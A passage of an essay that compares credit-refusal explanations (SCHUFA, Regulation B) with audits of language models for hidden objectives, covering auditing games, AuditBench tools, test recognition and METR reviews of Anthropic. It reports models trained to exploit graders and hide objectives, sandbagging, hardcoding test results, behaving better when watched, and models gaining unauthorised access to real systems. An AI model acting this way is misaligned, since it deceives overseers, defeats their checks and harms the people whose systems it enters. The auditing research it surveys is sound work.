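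Jana also cannot find out from the table why a particular lender refused her. Lenders choose their own cut-offs and may consider other facts, such as income, which SCHUFA does not score. Regional banks use additional factors, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Kreditverträge*. If Jana had an unpaid default on her file, SCHUFA would report the default to the lender instead of sending a score.

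The lender may not have used the new score. When SCHUFA described the changeover, only about 25% of the companies that had bought its industry scores were using the new one, though SCHUFA expected the share to reach about half by the end of 2026. Companies can keep using the old scores until the end of 2028. If Jana's bank still uses an old score, her sum correctly explains the new score, but that score played no part in the refusal.

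In September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* revealed that banks can buy a separate mortgage score, which uses different criteria and weights. SCHUFA also offers business customers up to 40 further pieces of information, such as how many loans a person has. IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026) accepts that a bank should not assess a mortgage of 500,000 euros in the same way as a loan of 5,000 euros, but accuses SCHUFA of wasting the trust its new score had begun to earn. The criticism is fair, because SCHUFA had advertised the new score as one that both consumers and companies see. A consumer who studies the public table before applying for a mortgage may be looking at different criteria and weights from those behind the score the bank uses.

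### Reasons for refusal in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant its specific principal reasons or tell her that she has a right to ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. The reasons must also be factors that the lender actually considered, so the regulation contains a factivity condition, as the EU judgment in CK's case does.

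The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that disclosing more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is enough. It must name the factors it actually used, even if she may not see how they relate to creditworthiness; the commentary gives the age of her car as an example. In Selbst and Barocas's terms, the lender must disclose a nonintuitive rule but need not make sense of it.

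To decide which factors were the principal ones, a lender has to compare the applicant with other people. Under the commentary, a lender that uses a scoring system can choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either of people who only just passed or of all applicants. It may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results. The choice of comparison can change which factors count as principal, just as the choice of baseline can change Shapley values.

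Suppose an American lender used SCHUFA's table, set its pass mark at 650 and refused Jana, who has 641 points. The averages below are invented. The people who just passed average 657 points in total, and all applicants average 785.

| Criterion | Jana | Average of those who just passed | Jana's shortfall | Average of all applicants | Jana's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account and card applications | 44 | 92 | 48 | 74 | 30 |
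| Credit checks by non-banks | 71 | 85 | 14 | 80 | 9 |
| Time at current address | 6 | 12 | 6 | 62 | 56 |
| Mortgage | 0 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 23 | 22 | none | 60 | 37 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 23 | 22 | none | 50 | 27 |

On the other six criteria, Jana equals or beats both averages.

If the lender gives two reasons and compares her with applicants who barely passed, it would cite her recent applications for accounts and cards, and the credit checks by other companies. If it compares her with all applicants, it would cite her short time at her address and the age of her credit card. The two letters would have no reason in common, although both would be true and both methods are acceptable. With four reasons each, the letters would share two, the applications and the address.

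The lists differ because Jana's short history sets her apart from the average applicant but not from people who barely pass, most of whom also have short histories.

She would probably respond differently to the two letters. The first would encourage her to stop applying for accounts and cards, and she would pass with 679 points once the older application dropped out of the count. After the second, she might conclude that she could only wait for years. Neither letter would have to state that she was nine points short or that the second application had lowered her score by 38 points. She could work out both if she had the table and the pass mark.

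The two comparisons answer questions with different contrast classes. One is why Jana failed when others narrowly passed, and the other is why she scored lower than the average applicant. The first is usually closer to what a refused applicant needs to know, because she is trying to reach the pass mark, not the average, but the commentary leaves the choice to the lender.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for Regulation B, said in a 2022 circular that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithms are too complex to explain. The bureau can withdraw its guidance, as it did with 67 documents in May 2025, but the duty to give reasons comes from the Act.

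In November 2025 the bureau proposed removing a different protection from Regulation B, the "effects test", under which a lender may have to justify a neutral-looking criterion if it puts, for example, one ethnic group at a disadvantage. The proposal did not change the duty to give reasons. Without the effects test, an applicant would still learn that her length of residence had counted against her, but she would lose one way of making the lender justify using it.

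## Auditors searching a language model for a hidden objective

An auditor of a language model has to find out what it tends to do, including in situations nobody has tried, whereas a refused applicant asks about only one decision. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors can do this. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded it, then asked four teams who knew nothing about this training to find out what was wrong with the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective.

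The grader in this kind of training is usually a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. Its predictions are sometimes wrong. If the reward model overrates long answers, for example, training will produce a model that pads its answers, even if users prefer short ones. Marks and colleagues also trained their model to conceal its objective, so the teams could not rely on asking the model what it was.

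### What an auditor has to explain

An auditor who notices the padding has found a behaviour, but not yet an objective. The model may just have a habit of writing at length, or it may produce whatever the grader overrates. Both explanations fit the padded answers, but they predict different behaviour if the model learns that the grader also overrates flattery, because only a model that exploits the grader would start to flatter. On Woodward's account, a good explanation must correctly describe how behaviour would change when conditions change in this way. Calculating one padded answer from the weights wouldn't show the auditor how the model's behaviour would change.

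Tests can also miss a disposition completely if they cover the wrong situations. Suppose an auditor of the toy credit model submits thousands of applicants with good incomes, none more than a month in arrears. Every score equals 2·x1 − x2, so she concludes that each month in arrears lowers the score by one point. For someone who earns 2,000 euros a month and is two months behind, her formula predicts a score of 2 and an approval, but the model's actual score is −1. If she could read the six weights, she would see the extra penalty immediately.

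### The case against querying alone

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument about AI systems in general. An auditor with *black-box* access can only submit inputs and read outputs. A finite number of queries can reveal a failure but, without further assumptions, cannot rule out others. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

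An auditor with *white-box* access, meaning access to the model's weights and internal activity, can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a failure. For language models, the resulting inputs are often gibberish that no human tester would think of typing. The auditor can also train the model a little further on a few harmful examples to see whether abilities that the developer tried to remove come back.

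Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have *outside-the-box* access to information such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. For example, an auditor who knows that a model was trained on the judgements of an unrepresentative group can test for the biases that group is likely to have.

Casper and colleagues give a less convincing example, in which an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users by adapting to their politics. They suggest checking whether a classifier can tell conservative users from liberal ones by the model's internal activity. If no classifier could, that would be better evidence against pandering than any number of sample conversations. But a user who writes "I am a conservative" has put the information into the input, and a classifier can often recover such information even from a network with random weights, as the probes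 on BERT did. The classifier would therefore nearly always succeed, and its success would not show that the model panders.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Auditing games with human teams are hard to repeat, because auditors are scarce and nobody can play again after learning the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor, as Trenton Bricken and colleagues had done in 2025 when they audited the model from the original game.

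They trained copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty or a habit of inventing citations. They instilled each behaviour in two ways. One used 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other used 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had observed it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate answers that did not reveal the behaviour or by a stronger method that also penalised confessions. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of behaviour, instilling method and training against confession.

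The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model. In most runs it also had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each model and tool. Some of the overall success rates were:

| Tool in addition to chat | Uses internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
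| Text completion, with a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | No | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Yes | 22.3% |

In text completion, the audited model continues a piece of raw text outside the usual chat format. In prefilling, the agent supplies the first words of the model's answer. The helper model writes many varied prompts for these tools. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the tools worked no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent often didn't use them. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it.

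White-box tools helped on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessions. Five such tools averaged a success rate of 46.9% on these models, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models that had learned from conversations and received the same weaker training, the tools made almost no difference. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points.

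Sparse autoencoders did help with one model, which was biased against AI regulation. The agent discovered the bias in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the autoencoder, because features for AI governance and regulation led it to ask about policy. But it succeeded in 15 runs with prefilling and a helper, neither of which required access to the model's internals.

Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. No white-box tool helped the agent find this. The decisive clue came when the agent had the model write users' messages. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training data, which the agent never saw, contained such users. The agent then claimed to work for different companies and noticed the favouritism. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model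 and 14 of 16 on another.

The agent, Haiku 4.5, sometimes failed even when it had the right evidence. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that contained the expected test results. The autoencoder picked out features for the format of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might have followed up the hint, so these results reflect Haiku 4.5's ability to use the tools more than the limits of the tools themselves.

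Success rates may also be lower in real audits. Sheshadri and colleagues instilled each behaviour with a short, narrow round of training, which may leave clearer traces than a tendency that develops over a model's whole training. Even so, the average success rate on the hardest group of models was only 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat on that group by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The agent also worked from the premise that there was a behaviour to find. Since all 56 models had one, the success rates do not measure how often it would report a hidden behaviour in a model without one. Results with honesty steering suggest that such false positives could be a serious problem. This tool changes a model's internal activity in a direction associated with honest answers, but the steered models often gave answers admitting to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

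Another auditing game, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), supports Casper and colleagues' position. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the game's auditors could not identify, with black-box access alone, models that were "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly on ability tests. That is plausible, because a model that hides an ability gives the same answers as one that lacks it.

### Interpretability as one means among several

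In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argued that interpretability has no special value of its own. As Pedeferri (2021) summarises her argument, people want interpretable systems in order to make sure that AI is ethical and trustworthy, and other methods may achieve this too. She also thinks that tracing the causes of an output inside a network doesn't justify it. Someone who asks a person for the reasons behind an answer doesn't want to hear which neurons fired.

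The results on the 56 models support her first argument. Auditors looking for a hidden behaviour have good reason to try a wide range of prompts before they study the internals. Access to the weights still allows more scrutiny in principle, as Casper and colleagues say, because an auditor with the weights can also use every black-box method. But the agent had limited time, and on many models the white-box tools led it away from questions that would have revealed the behaviour.

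Krishnan's point about justification matters less here, because an auditor looking for a hidden objective wants to know what causes the model's behaviour, whereas a refused loan applicant may want to know whether the lender's reasons were good. An account of what happens inside the network is at least the right kind of answer to the auditor's question.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a position between the two. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more. It claims that black-box audits have the advantage of results that are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. This holds for the toy credit model, which gives an auditor's invented applicant the same score as a real one, but it may not hold for a language model that can detect when somebody is testing it.

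### Models that recognise a test

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, raised this concern about Claude Opus 4.6. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that the model would sabotage the work of people who used it. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Its main disagreement was about how likely Anthropic's tests were to detect any misaligned behaviour. The model might have behaved better because it recognised the tests, and METR knew of mild misbehaviour that the tests had missed. METR said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without major incidents.

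Internal evidence is especially useful when a model may recognise that it is being tested. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's researchers looked for patterns of internal activity associated with recognising a test, and suppressed them. With some of the patterns suppressed, the model misbehaved more often, which suggests that its normal test results made it look somewhat better behaved than it was. The experiment changes an internal state and measures what the model then does, so it fits Woodward's account better than a description of the state alone would. But the false confessions under honesty steering show that such changes can create misbehaviour as well as uncover it, so researchers also need to suppress unrelated patterns for comparison.

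Ordinary testing can still reveal serious problems. The UK's AI Security Institute asked another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic uses on generally released models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

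Forty-three runs were enough to reveal the behaviour because it was common. If the model had done this in only 1% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once would have been about 35% (1 − 0.99⁴³). This calculation applies only to situations like the one in the test.

Four other incidents raised the question of how to explain the model's behaviour. In each, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to other people's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Its instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin that includes a letter from Anthropic to Congress. In the letter, Anthropic called such incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not evidence of misaligned goals.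 It later retreated from this claim.

Van Fraassen's contrast classes separate two questions here. The misconfiguration explains why the models broke into real systems instead of simulated ones, but not why a model would continue instead of stopping if it noticed signs that the systems were real. An auditor could investigate the second question by repeating the evaluation in a sealed network and varying how strongly the evidence suggests that the targets are real.

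The search for these incidents also shows how hard it is to audit behaviour at scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. A fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search had missed, and staff noticed the gap only while gathering records requested by METR, an outside evaluator. METR's request thus helped to expose the incident without anyone having to look inside the model. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

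### Low risk because of limited capabilities

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this rating by arguing that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities that would let them cause harm unnoticed, and that severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic also expects safeguards to prevent much of the harm that could still occur. It bases the claim about misalignment on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, how it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. The report lists as one limitation that models may recognise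 evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

METR published its assessment of this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

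A model that is too weak to cause a catastrophe will not cause one, whatever its objectives. The review therefore accepts an explanation of the low risk that includes almost nothing about the models' dispositions. This reassurance will weaken as models become more capable, and testers already struggle to measure their capabilities. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgement partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

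Jurkovic and colleagues based the October review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. The reviewers did not change their conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text.

### What laws and pledges ask of outside auditors

The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026 that Illinois had passed the first US state law requiring annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI. The audits start in 2028. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's will do the same from January 2027. Federal legislation could change these requirements. According to Mowshowitz, a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would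 have overridden much state law.

At the federal level, companies have so far made only voluntary commitments. In September 2026 they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

How much such audits reveal depends on what the auditors are allowed to see. Casper and colleagues suggested that developers could protect their secrets by letting auditors run analyses through a restricted interface or work on site, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities. *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* describes a pilot in which METR examined companies more broadly, assessing the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were using internally.

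In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. It said that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not, for example, own shares in the company they evaluate. Jurkovic and colleagues had begun their review under the earlier arrangement, without employee-like access.

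Giving an auditor more access does not guarantee that the public can check the findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers advance faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

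In CK's case, a court or the data protection authority decides how much of the credit bureau's secret she may see, but Anthropic itself decided what METR could publish.
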